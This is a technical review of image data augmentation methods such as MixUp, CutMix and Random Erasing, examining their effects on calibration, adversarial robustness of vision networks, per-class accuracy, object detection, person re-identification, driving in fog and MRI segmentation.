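In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other images to a person. Its quality depends on how many errors remain for a given share of images handed over. In the three-bin example, handing over the two less confident bins would lower the error rate from 32% to 25%, but a person would have to review half of the images.

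Calibration alone is not enough for choosing which images to hand over to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a classifier that guesses at random and gives every class about the same probability is approximately calibrated, yet its confidence is no help in making that choice. MixUp's underconfidence does no harm here if the images stay in the same order of confidence and the developer adjusts the threshold. But a 90% threshold carried over from an ordinary network could send a person most of the images that a MixUp network classifies correctly.

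Shift makes it harder to choose a confidence threshold, because the threshold only keeps working if confidence falls along with accuracy. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested this by adding increasingly strong random perturbations to STL-10 images. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first but rose again as the images moved further from the training data, so a system with a fixed threshold could refer moderately perturbed images to a person yet act on the most perturbed ones. After temperature scaling, confidence dropped sharply even when the perturbation barely changed the image, which would send people many images that the network could still classify. The MixUp network's confidence fell gradually, much as its accuracy did. At one very strong perturbation, it was still about 25% accurate, while the ordinary network was no better than chance at 10%.

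## Adversarial inputs and classes that get worse

The perturbations in those confidence tests were random. An attacker instead looks for the small change that does the most damage, and a network that copes well with random noise may still fail on almost every deliberately altered image. Even without an attacker, augmentation can lower accuracy on particular classes while average accuracy rises.

### Weak and strong attacks

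Suppose an attacker may change each pixel of an image $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. The most damaging change $\delta$ is the one that gives the highest loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

Practical attacks only approximate this maximum. A one-step attack computes whether each pixel should become brighter or darker to raise the loss, then changes every pixel at once. A ten-step attack makes smaller changes and repeats the calculation after each one, so later steps can correct earlier ones.

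Zhang and colleagues tried both on ResNet-101 networks trained on ImageNet, changing each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target network. In a black-box attack, the attacker prepares the images on a different network, here another ordinary ResNet-101, and hopes they also fool the target. The table gives error rates.

| Attack | Ordinary training | MixUp |
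|---|---|---|
| White box, one step | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| White box, ten steps | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Black box, one step | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Black box, ten steps | 57.3% | 40.9% |

The MixUp paper describes the first result as "2.7 times more robust", which is the ratio of the accuracies, 24.8% to 9.3%. The ratio of the error rates is only 1.2. Under the ten-step attack, accuracy was 0.4% with MixUp and 0.1% with ordinary training. The ratio of those accuracies is four, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that MixUp is four times as robust to this attack, and they say that neither network withstands it. MixUp did worse than ordinary training under the same attack by top-5 error (95.8% against 93.4%), which counts a mistake only if the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses.

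A model that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. The one-step attack works only if the loss keeps rising in the direction calculated at the original image. If that direction soon changes, the attack can miss a nearby image that the model misclassifies. The ten-step attack found such an image for nearly every photograph, so MixUp had made these images harder to reach in one step but had not removed them.

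The black-box results look better, but they overstate MixUp's robustness. The attacker's network had the same architecture and kind of training as the ordinary target, so the two probably shared many weaknesses. An attacker who prepared the images on a second MixUp network might well remove much of MixUp's advantage.

Other augmentations do no better against strong attacks. Yoo and Yoon tested RandAugment, AugMix and three other methods with a multi-step attack that limits the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, the error was 98.5% with ordinary training and between 99.5% and 100% with the augmentations. When the attack limited the total size of the change instead, AugMix reduced the error from 77.7% to 70.7% and RandAugment to 76.3%. But on Tiny-ImageNet, AugMix raised the error from 57.9% to 61.1%.

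### AGVBench: more accurate and easier to fool

Vein recognition identifies people from near-infrared images of their palms or fingers. It is a security technology, so deliberate attacks are a realistic concern. AGVBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, compares 30 methods of augmenting images or softening labels, using five datasets and seven networks.

MixUp was among the most accurate methods on unaltered palm images. On the smallest palm dataset, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 71.5% to 95.3%, but on one finger dataset it lowered the same network's accuracy from 84.5% to 79.9%. The next table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on TJU600, a set of 12,000 palm images, under white-box attacks.

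| Training | No attack | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 40.9% | 30.5% |
| MixUp | 93.9% | 18.8% | 4.9% |
| CutMix | 93.0% | 51.5% | 28.1% |
| Cutout | 87.4% | 32.8% | 16.1% |
| Random Erasing | 87.4% | 50.1% | 40.8% |
| AutoAugment | 88.3% | 37.2% | 22.5% |
| Random noise | 85.2% | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Label smoothing | 94.9% | 75.2% | 70.4% |

These attacks could change a pixel by at most 0.2 brightness levels, a twentieth of the limit in Zhang and colleagues' test. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so saving an attacked image would normally round the change away. The test therefore measures how sensitive a network is to tiny changes rather than simulating a practical attack on a photograph. MixUp made this network much more sensitive, while label smoothing made it far less sensitive.

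Li and colleagues blame MixUp's soft labels, which they say blur the boundaries between classes and give the attack more gradient to exploit. Their own results contradict this, because label smoothing also trains on soft labels, and it beat ordinary training under the ten-step attack on all seven networks, on both TJU600 and a second palm dataset, SCUT1100.

Low confidence can't be the cause either, because label smoothing produced more underconfidence than MixUp and much better resistance. The expected calibration error on TJU600 was 8% for ordinary training, 34% for MixUp and 48% for label smoothing. Li and colleagues describe many of the mixing methods as overconfident, but at 94% accuracy a calibration error of 34% must be mostly underconfidence, as it was for strong MixUp on CIFAR-10.

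Blending the images may matter more than softening the labels. MixUp trains a network to shift its prediction when a faint trace of another person's veins appears, whereas label smoothing softens the label without changing the image. That could make a MixUp network sensitive to small changes, but it doesn't explain why the effect varies so much between networks. Across the 14 combinations of network and palm dataset, MixUp lowered accuracy under the ten-step attack in eight and raised it in six. For a small vision transformer on SCUT1100, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 72.6%.

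The ResNet-18 result is therefore not a general rule, but it does show that a developer can't infer resistance to attack from clean accuracy. Label smoothing's success also needs testing with a larger limit and other kinds of attack before anyone relies on it.

Li and colleagues also tested occlusion by blanking a square that covered up to half of each palm image. Accuracy stayed fairly stable with Cutout, CutMix and PuzzleMix, which mixes images according to which regions matter most, but fell quickly with the other methods they tested. Cutout's result is unsurprising because its training images closely resemble the blanked test images, but CutMix and PuzzleMix never train on blank areas. Despite tolerating missing regions, the Cutout model was only about half as accurate as an ordinarily trained one under a ten-step attack. On SCUT1100, Cutout also lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on intact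 images from 96.1% to 86.9%.

### Adding augmentation to adversarial training

Adversarial training, the standard defence, looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest loss on attacked training images:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Augmentation can come either before the attack, which then starts from a blended or partly erased image, or after it. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) tried both orders on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small network, and measured accuracy under several attacks with a limit of 8 brightness levels. The two attacks in the table both take 20 steps but optimize different objectives.

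| Augmentation | No attack | Standard attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| MixUp, before | 62.7% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| MixUp, after | 74.0% | 39.9% | 40.3% |
| Cutout, before | 70.1% | 36.5% | 40.8% |
| Cutout, after | 69.7% | 27.6% | 28.5% |
| CutMix, before | 62.6% | 40.7% | 48.4% |
| CutMix, after | 72.2% | 40.6% | 44.1% |

Every augmentation lowered the network's accuracy under the standard attack. Under the other, applying CutMix before the attack appeared to raise accuracy by almost 8 points. An attacker can choose whichever attack works better, so the lower of the two accuracies matters. It is 40.6% without augmentation and between 39.9% and 40.9% with MixUp or CutMix, a difference too small to show whether they help or hurt. Cutout clearly lowered it.

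Huang and colleagues offer an explanation based on spatial frequency. Like Yin and colleagues, they found that adversarially trained networks rely mostly on low frequencies. Cutout removes some low-frequency information, while MixUp and CutMix don't specifically strengthen the network's use of it. A simpler possibility is that ResNet-20 is too small for the combined task. Blending before the attack lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points, as one would expect from a network that can't fit its training data.

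Larger networks often have the opposite problem, robust overfitting. Late in adversarial training, their accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall even though training continues to go well. Earlier researchers had found that Cutout and MixUp slowed this decline but gave no better result than stopping training at the best moment.

In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) improved adversarial robustness by combining augmentation with weight averaging, which averages the network's weights from many points in training into a single network. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with a 40-step attack. The network still suffered from robust overfitting with Cutout but not with CutMix. The averaged CutMix network kept improving throughout training and ended well above the best result with any other augmentation they compared. Averaging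 presumably works best when training produces a long run of good networks to average, as it does with CutMix but not with Cutout. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports the same difference, but it shares much of its text with this paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

CutMix can strengthen adversarial training when the network is large enough and the developer also averages its weights, but defending the network still requires adversarial training.

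### Printed patches

Unlike the attacks above, which make tiny changes to every pixel, an adversarial patch completely changes a small area. For example, it can be a printed sticker whose pattern pushes a network toward the wrong class. The patch also hides what is behind it, so one might hope that Cutout or Random Erasing would help.

Cutout and Random Erasing should help when an adversarial patch hides part of an object. A network that can recognize a stop sign from part of its surface has an advantage when a sticker covers the rest. But a patch is dangerous mainly because of the pattern it adds. Cutout fills its square with a uniform color and Random Erasing usually fills its rectangle with random noise, so neither trains the network to ignore a pattern designed to stand out.

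CutMix may make a network more vulnerable to adversarial stickers, because its mixed labels teach the network to respond to whatever a patch shows. The response should be proportional to the patch's area, which would limit the influence of a small sticker, but an attacker would design the sticker to have more influence than its area warrants. In Marcu and Prügel-Bennett's tests on CIFAR-10, even plain black patches misled CutMix networks more than ordinary networks.

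Good occlusion scores are therefore no evidence of protection against adversarial patches. A fair test would let the attacker design a new patch for the network trained with erasing, since one made for an ordinary network could fail just because the networks differ.

### How the average can hide a loss

Augmentation can also change which classes a network gets right. Suppose a network reads two kinds of speed-limit sign, and an augmentation changes its accuracy as follows (invented figures):

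| Sign | Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,500 | 92% | 97% |
| 30 | 100 | 88% | 70% |
| All | 1,600 | 91.8% | 95.3% |

The network now reads 75 more of the "80" signs correctly and 18 fewer of the "30" signs. Average accuracy rises by 3.5 points, but the error rate on "30" signs rises from 12% to 30%, and a car that reads 30 as 80 may speed through a residential street. A developer who looks only at average accuracy would still adopt the augmentation, and so would AutoAugment's search, because its reward is average accuracy.

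Erasing could produce a loss like this. An "80" with the left side of its 8 covered looks like a "30". If the training set has the same proportions as the test set and erasing does this to a tenth of the "80" signs, the network sees 150 images that look like "30" but have the label "80", and only 100 real "30" signs. For images with this appearance, the prediction with the lowest loss is 60% "80", so the network will misread real "30" signs. In general, class $b$ takes over images of appearance $x$ from class $a$ when

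$$\pi_b\, p_b(x) > \pi_a\, p_a(x),$$

where $\pi$ is how common a class is and $p(x)$ is how often its augmented images look like $x$. Rare classes are the most exposed. In practice the erased square would often give the covered signs away, so the loss would be smaller than this calculation suggests.

### Losses on ImageNet

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) showed in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* that augmentation can lower accuracy on individual classes. When they added random crops to the training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46%. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs of each class, out of 50,000 in total, so this drop lowers overall accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points and is easy to miss.

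A fall of 22 points is large, even though chance affects figures based on so few photographs per class and the worst of 1,000 classes will always look bad. Weight decay had similar effects in their experiments, although it doesn't alter images and so can't make one class look like another. Regularization in general seems to favour some classes over others, so MixUp probably does too.

*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to methods that mix images, such as MixUp and CutMix. So even when MixUp raises average accuracy, it may not improve every class.

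### Ambiguous labels

Some of these losses may be artifacts of labeling. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, although many photographs show several objects and some classes are hard to tell apart. For example, a network might be tested on 100 photographs of desks, each showing a keyboard and a mouse, with half labeled "keyboard" and half labeled "mouse". If it answers "keyboard" for 60% of each half and "mouse" for the rest, it scores 60% on keyboards and 40% on mice. If augmentation makes it answer "keyboard" for only 40% of each half, keyboard accuracy falls by 20 points, even though the network recognizes both objects as well as before. It would score 100% both times if either answer counted as correct.

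In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) studied the affected classes using annotations that list every valid label for a photograph. Most of these classes were ambiguous, tended to appear together or differed only in fine details, and augmentation made the network favor one of two closely related classes. The better labels explained many of the reported losses, but not all of them. Confusing classes that differ only in fine details can still be a mistake even when the labels are complete. Barn spiders and garden spiders, for example, are separate species, so confusing them is an error if the photograph shows enough to tell them apart.

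### Remedies

In the speed-limit example, the developer has to erase less of the "80" signs, because the erased versions are the misleading images. Stopping augmentation of the class that suffers would achieve nothing. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise varied the augmentation by class, based on which classes a network confuses, and this improved accuracy on the classes that augmentation had harmed. The developer has to find the confusions first, which is easier with two signs than with 1,000 classes.

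*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) treats training as a two-player game, in which one player improves the classifier while the other shifts weight toward classes that are doing badly. This resembles GroupDRO, but it needs only the class labels. The paper measures the harm by the range of accuracy across classes and how much augmentation widens it:

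$$\Delta = \big(\max_k \mathrm{acc}_k - \min_k \mathrm{acc}_k\big)_{\text{with}} - \big(\max_k \mathrm{acc}_k - \min_k \mathrm{acc}_k\big)_{\text{without}}.$$

In the speed-limit example, the range grows from 4 to 27 points, so $\Delta$ is 23. The paper tested its method on five datasets and reports that the method reduced this widening. But a method can also narrow the range by making the best class worse, and the range can widen when every class improves but some improve more. A developer worried about "30" signs should look directly at the accuracy on those signs.

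Detecting a drop in one class's accuracy takes enough test images of that class. With 100 signs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a fall from 88% stands out. With ten signs, the same fall would mean about two more mistakes, which could easily be chance. Ordinary test sets are therefore least likely to reveal this kind of harm in rare classes, which are also the most exposed to it.

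## Object detection, driving and medical imaging

Most of the networks so far were classifiers, which give one answer for a whole image. Driving and medical imaging usually also require locating things in the image. A detector draws a box around each object and names its class, while a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, producing a mask of a heart chamber, for example. An augmentation that moves, covers or blends pixels may also have to change the boxes and masks, because they mark places in the image.

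### Labels with a location

Colour changes leave boxes and masks as they are, but geometric operations do not. Mirroring an image of width $W$ moves a box that ran from $x_1$ to $x_2$ so that it runs from $W-x_2$ to $W-x_1$. Rotation is more awkward, because boxes have to stay upright. The usual solution is to draw the smallest upright box around the four rotated corners. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the software rotates the image by 30 degrees. The new box has a width of

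$$40\cos 30^\circ + 100 \sin 30^\circ \approx 85$$

pixels and a height of about 107, which gives it more than twice the area of the old one. If the pedestrian is roughly an ellipse, a tight box would measure only about 61 by 89.

The difference can affect a detector's score because a predicted box counts as correct only if its class is right and it overlaps enough with the true box. Researchers measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The loose box and the tight one have an IoU of 0.60. A detector that learned to draw such loose boxes would pass a test that requires an IoU of 0.5 but fail one that requires 0.75.

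In *Learning Data Augmentation Strategies for Object Detection*, Zoph, Cubuk and colleagues (2019) write that researchers had studied augmentation less for detection than for classification partly because of the need to handle bounding boxes. Segmentation masks are easier to rotate because each pixel can keep its label when it moves.

MixUp needs a different change. Averaging the coordinates of a box on the left and a box on the right would produce a box in the middle, possibly around nothing. A detector therefore has to keep the boxes from both images. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, describe a version called LossMix, which averages the losses instead of the labels. In outline, if $B_i$ and $B_j$ are the boxes in the two images and $\ell_b$ is the loss on box $b$, the total is

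$$\lambda \sum_{b \in B_i} \ell_b + (1-\lambda) \sum_{b \in B_j} \ell_b.$$

For a classifier, this is the same as ordinary MixUp, since cross-entropy is linear in the label:

$$\ell\big(p,\, \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j\big) = \lambda\, \ell(p, y_i) + (1-\lambda)\, \ell(p, y_j).$$

In segmentation, MixUp can average the masks. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a pixel that shows heart muscle in one scan and background in the other gets the label 0.7 muscle and 0.3 background. CutMix can paste part of a mask along with the pixels, so no pixel needs a mixed label.

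Developers can also apply the augmentation earlier, when training the classifier on which a detector is built, so that they don't have to change any boxes. *InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) uses PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object, to compare detectors built this way. Replacing a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way with one trained using CutMix raised mean average precision (mAP) from 76.7 to 77.6 for one detector and from 75.6 to 76.7 for another. The paper's own method, which edits prominent patches with a generative model and blends them back into the same image, reached 80.5 and 79.7. The test photographs also came from PASCAL VOC, so these gains do not show that the detectors cope better with occlusion or new conditions.

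### Erasing inside each object

A rectangle placed at random in a street scene will often miss the pedestrians. When the training data include bounding boxes, the software can place rectangles inside them. Zhong and colleagues compared Random Erasing across the whole image, erasing inside each object's box separately, and doing both. They lowered the maximum size of the rectangle from 40% of the area to 20%. The detector was Fast R-CNN, and the table gives its mAP on the VOC 2007 test set.

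| Erasing | Trained on VOC 2007 | Trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 74.8 |
| Anywhere in the image | 70.5 | 75.6 |
| Inside each object's box | 71.0 | 75.8 |
| Both | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The order is the same in both columns, which makes it more credible, but the half-point steps are small and Zhong and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs. Erasing in both places also scored slightly higher than A-Fast-RCNN, which reached 71.0 with the smaller training set. A-Fast-RCNN trains a second network to hide the parts of objects whose removal hurts detection most, and random rectangles appear to work about as well.

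With the smaller training set, about three-fifths of the average gain came from potted plants, televisions and bottles, which improved by 8 to 11 points each. With the larger set, none of the three improved by more than 2 points, and the gain on people fell from 4.0 points to 0.2. Erasing therefore seems to make up partly for a shortage of training images, so a company with millions of labelled pedestrians might gain little from it on ordinary test scenes. Erasing could still improve detection of hidden pedestrians, but mAP combines hidden and visible objects, so these results can't show whether it does.

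### Policies learned for detectors

Zoph and colleagues adapted AutoAugment's search to object detection. The search can choose colour changes, geometric operations that move the bounding boxes, and operations that apply only inside the boxes. According to the paper's supplement, the software applies or skips this last kind separately for each box, and leaves the box's size and position unchanged. It could slant one pedestrian, for example, and leave the street and the other pedestrians as they were. The search can also choose Cutout, with grey squares up to 60 pixels wide.

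The next table shows how much each group of operations added to the score of a RetinaNet detector with a ResNet-50 backbone on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Each score is an average over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so loosely drawn boxes lower it.

| Operations in the policy | mAP |
|---|---|
| None beyond standard augmentation | 36.7 |
| Colour | 37.5 |
| Colour and geometric | 38.6 |
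| Colour, geometric and inside boxes | 39.0 |

When the operations were added in this order, the geometric ones contributed nearly half of the 2.3-point gain, so the benefit of varied positions and shapes apparently outweighs any harm from loose bounding boxes. Zoph and colleagues point out that replacing the ResNet-50 with a ResNet-101 gained slightly less, 2.1 points. Unlike augmentation, a larger network also adds computation every time the detector runs.

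The policy found on COCO also raised mAP on PASCAL VOC by 2.7 points, so developers can probably reuse it without a new search. But VOC, like COCO, consists of everyday photographs, so this gain is weak evidence that the policy would help in fog or in a new country. *Scale Aware Automatic Augmentation for Object Detection* (2021) later reported higher COCO scores than this policy, MixUp or GridMask, but that comparison also used only ordinary scenes.

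### Matching people across cameras

Person re-identification means finding the same person in images from different cameras. The software ranks a gallery of images by their similarity to a query image. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked image shows the right person. The people in the test set do not appear in training, so the network has to learn to compare people in general.

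Person re-identification is an obvious use for Random Erasing because cars, bags and other people often block part of the person. Zhong and colleagues tested it with seven combinations of method and network on three datasets, and rank-1 accuracy rose every time. On CUHK03, the accuracy of the TriNet method with a ResNet-50 rose from 49.86% to 58.14% with hand-drawn boxes, and from 50.50% to 55.50% with boxes from an automatic detector.

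The same network gained much less on the other two datasets, 1.3 points on Market-1501 and 0.5 on DukeMTMC-reID. CUHK03 has about 10 images of each person, while the training sets of Market and Duke have about 17 and 24. Zhong and colleagues attribute the larger gain on CUHK03 to less overfitting, and one of their comparisons supports this. With another method, IDE, on the automatically detected CUHK03 boxes, ResNet-50 did worse than the smaller ResNet-34 without erasing (28.4% against 30.1%) but better with erasing (38.5% against 36.4%). As in object detection, erasing may have helped mainly because data were scarce, rather than because people were hidden in the test images.

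In all of these tests, the training and test images came from the same network of cameras. *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification* (2019) trained models on Market and tested them on Duke, and vice versa, adding improvements to the training recipe one at a time. The table shows rank-1 accuracy.

| Training recipe | Market to Duke | Duke to Market |
|---|---|---|
| Early version, without erasing | 26.3% | 39.7% |
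| The same, with erasing | 21.5% | 32.5% |
| Full version, with erasing | 27.5% | 47.4% |
| The same, without erasing | 41.4% | 54.3% |

Erasing hurt in all four comparisons, by 5 to 14 points. Zhong and colleagues had measured gains of 0.5 to 4.3 points for networks trained and tested on Duke. *A Person Re-identification Data Augmentation Method with Adversarial Defense Effect* (2021) reports the same problem. Its Market-to-Duke accuracy, after a step that refines the ranking, was 33.6% with erasing and 45.5% without. The paper's own augmentation raised the 33.6% only to 37.8%, so switching off erasing helped more. The paper builds on an existing baseline, probably the *Bag of Tricks* recipe, so it is not fully independent confirmation. *Fairest of Them All* (2019), whose goal was a strong baseline for new camera networks, left erasing out because of the earlier finding.

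The explanation in *Bag of Tricks* is that hiding regions makes the network learn more about the training domain. When a rectangle covers someone's coat, the network has to use subtler clues, some of which may work only for the cameras it trained on. For example, it might learn how one camera changes the colour of grey trousers compared with another, which would help with new people on the same cameras but not in a different city.

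A simple model shows how this could happen. Let $y$ be 1 if two images show the same person and −1 if they don't. The network has a clue $c$ that works everywhere and a clue $s$ that works only with the training cameras. Each equals $y$ plus random noise, with a variance of 0.25 for $c$ and 1 for $s$. The least-squares prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{6}s.$$

If erasing sets $c$ to zero in half of the training examples, it becomes

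$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{3}{8}s.$$

The network now relies three times as much on $s$ relative to $c$. On new cameras, where $s$ is pure noise, its error rate rises from about 4% to 13% if the noise is Gaussian. The figures are invented and the model omits erasing's benefit as a regularizer, so it shows only that training with missing evidence can shift a network toward evidence that doesn't transfer. Testing this explanation would require measuring which clues the networks use.

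A company has good reason to use Random Erasing if it trains and runs its system on the same cameras. If it sells one system to many sites, it should train versions with and without Random Erasing and compare them on a camera network left out of training.

### Driving scenes and fog

In *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf and Ulrich (2026) tested whether CutMix helps a car's vision system in fog. They trained six segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and applied CutMix to half of the training images. They then tested the networks on the dataset's validation scenes and on copies with three densities of simulated fog. Because every foggy image shows the same street as a clear one, a difference in location or traffic can't explain a fall in accuracy. The tests by Mahin and colleagues lacked this advantage because their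 foggy images came from another collection.

In the standard model of fog, an object at distance $d$ keeps a fraction $e^{-\beta d}$ of its contrast. At the middle fog density, $\beta$ is 0.01 per metre, so a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 82% of their contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 37%.

Accuracy is the IoU between predicted and true masks, averaged over classes. Landgraf and Ulrich also measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the share of wrongly classified pixels whose uncertainty is above the median for their image. The table gives averages over the six networks.

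| Measure | Clear, ordinary training | Clear, CutMix | Densest fog, ordinary training | Densest fog, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 74.7% | 75.1% | 58.5% | 58.6% |
| ECE | 3.2% | 3.3% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Wrong pixels marked uncertain | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.1% | 81.9% |

CutMix made almost no difference to average accuracy in dense fog. Individual networks lost up to 2 points or gained up to 3, so testing only one could have suggested that CutMix hurts or that it helps. The average result agrees with the CIFAR results, where CutMix did not protect classifiers against corruption.

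CutMix made confidence more reliable in fog, lowering the ECE of all six networks. A car that slows down when confidence is low would therefore respond somewhat better with CutMix, even though the network makes as many mistakes. The uncertainty marks are less useful in practice than they look because, by definition, they cover half of every image. Random marking would catch half of the errors, and a car can't treat half of the road as doubtful all the time. For the largest network, CutMix reduced the share of errors marked as uncertain, which Landgraf and Ulrich attribute to testing a poorly chosen saved version.

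Landgraf and Ulrich did not test night scenes or other cities, and their results concern classes of pixels rather than missed people. Onyenweaku and colleagues' miss rates show how serious occlusion is for a detector, but not how much erasing would help. A developer could measure that by training the same detector with and without erasing inside pedestrians' boxes, then comparing the miss rates on people behind real cars. Given Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results, people with hidden hips would need particular attention.

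### Editing the training images with a generative model

A blank rectangle looks nothing like the things that hide objects in real scenes, such as parked cars or bushes. Image-editing models can add realistic objects to a photograph, and Stein and colleagues tested whether this works better than crude occlusion. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage and tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles from seven of those types.

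Stein and colleagues prompted two image-editing models, Qwen and Flux, to add camouflage to the training photographs without changing the vehicle or the scene. The edits can make the original labels wrong, because a model may enlarge or remove a gun barrel or add a second vehicle. They therefore drew new boxes with an automatic detector, checked them by eye and discarded faulty images. For comparison, they covered 20–40% of each image with evenly spaced black bars. The next table gives mAP when a quarter of the training images were altered.

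| Altered training images | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Edited by Flux | 87.3 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Edited by Qwen | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Edited by fine-tuned Qwen | 86.1 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

On all camouflaged photographs together, mAP rose from 56.8 to 62.6 with black bars and to 69.9 with Qwen. The bars produced about 45% of Qwen's gain even though they do not resemble camouflage. This is evidence that training with artificial occlusion carries over to real objects, which tests with rectangles cannot show. Realistic occlusion helped more, especially for foliage, where Qwen added 20 points and the bars added 4.5. Training on a mixture of both did no better than Qwen alone.

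Realistic-looking images were not enough when they showed the wrong camouflage. Training on Flux's edits did no better overall than training on the bars (61.4 against 62.6), and Stein and colleagues found that Flux's camouflage often failed to match the description. Multi-spectral camouflage changes a vehicle's surface but leaves most of its shape visible, and neither editing model could produce it convincingly from a description. Training on those edits or on the bars appeared to lower the score on this type, though the differences are close to the variation between runs. When Stein and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of images with and without this camouflage, the score recovered to 76.5. It reached 79.8 when half of the training images were edited, but scores on the other types of camouflage fell somewhat.

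This fits the framework of Wiles and colleagues, in which an augmentation helps if it supplies the combinations missing from training. Stein and colleagues knew which combinations were missing, because they chose the camouflage in advance. A carmaker could add parked cars in front of pedestrians in its training images, but it would find it harder to anticipate everything that might hide them. The results come from a single detector and a small set of web photographs, so a road test could turn out differently.

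### MRI scans from new hospitals

MRI images vary with the scanner's settings, its faults and the patients, so a network trained at one hospital may do worse at another. In *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2026) tested MixUp on such shifts, together with Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation. The Fourier method treats a scan as a sum of waves and strengthens one chosen at random, which adds faint stripes to the image. The network trains on both the striped and unstriped scans, with the same mask for each.

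They used nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system that adapts its settings to each medical dataset. Its standard recipe already includes eight augmentations, such as rotation, noise and blur. The heart network trained on 100 scans from a hospital in Dijon and the prostate network on 139 scans. Each faced three tests:

- ordinary test scans from the same dataset (50 for the heart and 19 for the prostate)
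- the same scans with 14 simulated alterations, each at five strengths
- scans from a different dataset (268 heart scans from several centres and 141 prostate scans)

The score is the Dice coefficient, which compares the predicted region $A$ with the region $B$ that an expert marked:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

If both regions have 100 pixels and share 90 of them, the score is 90%. The table also includes CutMix experiments, which Vaish and colleagues describe as preliminary.

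| Added to the standard recipe | Heart, ordinary | Heart, altered | Heart, new dataset | Prostate, ordinary | Prostate, altered | Prostate, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.5% | 80.1% | 87.0% | 82.5% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| MixUp | 92.4% | 84.2% | 88.0% | 83.2% | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| Fourier | 92.0% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 82.6% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| MixUp and Fourier | 92.1% | 86.2% | 88.0% | 82.9% | 77.0% | 73.2% |
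| CutMix | 93.0% | 79.9% | 88.3% | 84.0% | 71.8% | 77.2% |
| All three | 92.6% | 86.2% | 88.0% | 83.9% | 77.5% | 77.1% |

MixUp and the Fourier method clearly improved relative robustness to the simulated alterations. Together they cut the heart network's drop in score on altered scans from 12.4 points to 5.9 and left its score on ordinary scans almost unchanged. But MixUp was effective only when combined with the standard augmentations. Without them, it raised the score on altered heart scans by only 0.5 points and lowered it on altered prostate scans by 0.9.

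Vaish and colleagues stress that the networks never trained on the 14 alterations, but some of the training images were altered in similar ways. The standard recipe includes rotation, scaling and contrast changes, which are also among the 14. The Fourier method resembles another, spike noise, in which a brief radio signal corrupts one point of the scanner's raw frequency data and leaves stripes across the image. Part of the Fourier method's gain may therefore come from training on a similar fault. MixUp does not closely resemble any of the alterations, so its gain is better evidence of general robustness.

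The ranking reversed on the new datasets, where CutMix had the highest score for both organs despite doing slightly worse than the standard recipe on altered scans. On a third organ, the brain, CutMix barely changed the score on altered scans (78.0% against 77.9%) but raised the score on a new dataset from 78.0% to 79.4%, about level with MixUp's 79.2%. A hospital that tested only simulated faults would reject CutMix, although it may be the best choice for scans from elsewhere. Perhaps the new datasets differ more in anatomy and framing than in noise or stripes. For the heart and prostate, combining all three methods kept most of the gains on both altered scans and new datasets.

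The Dice gains on new heart scans are small, but Dice gives little weight to errors at the edge of a large region. Vaish and colleagues also measured the distance between the predicted and true boundaries, ignoring the worst 5% of points. On the new heart scans, MixUp reduced this distance from 8.0 to 5.7 millimetres. On the new prostate scans, MixUp raised Dice from 55.8% to 61.7% in the outer zone of the gland but barely changed it in the inner zone.

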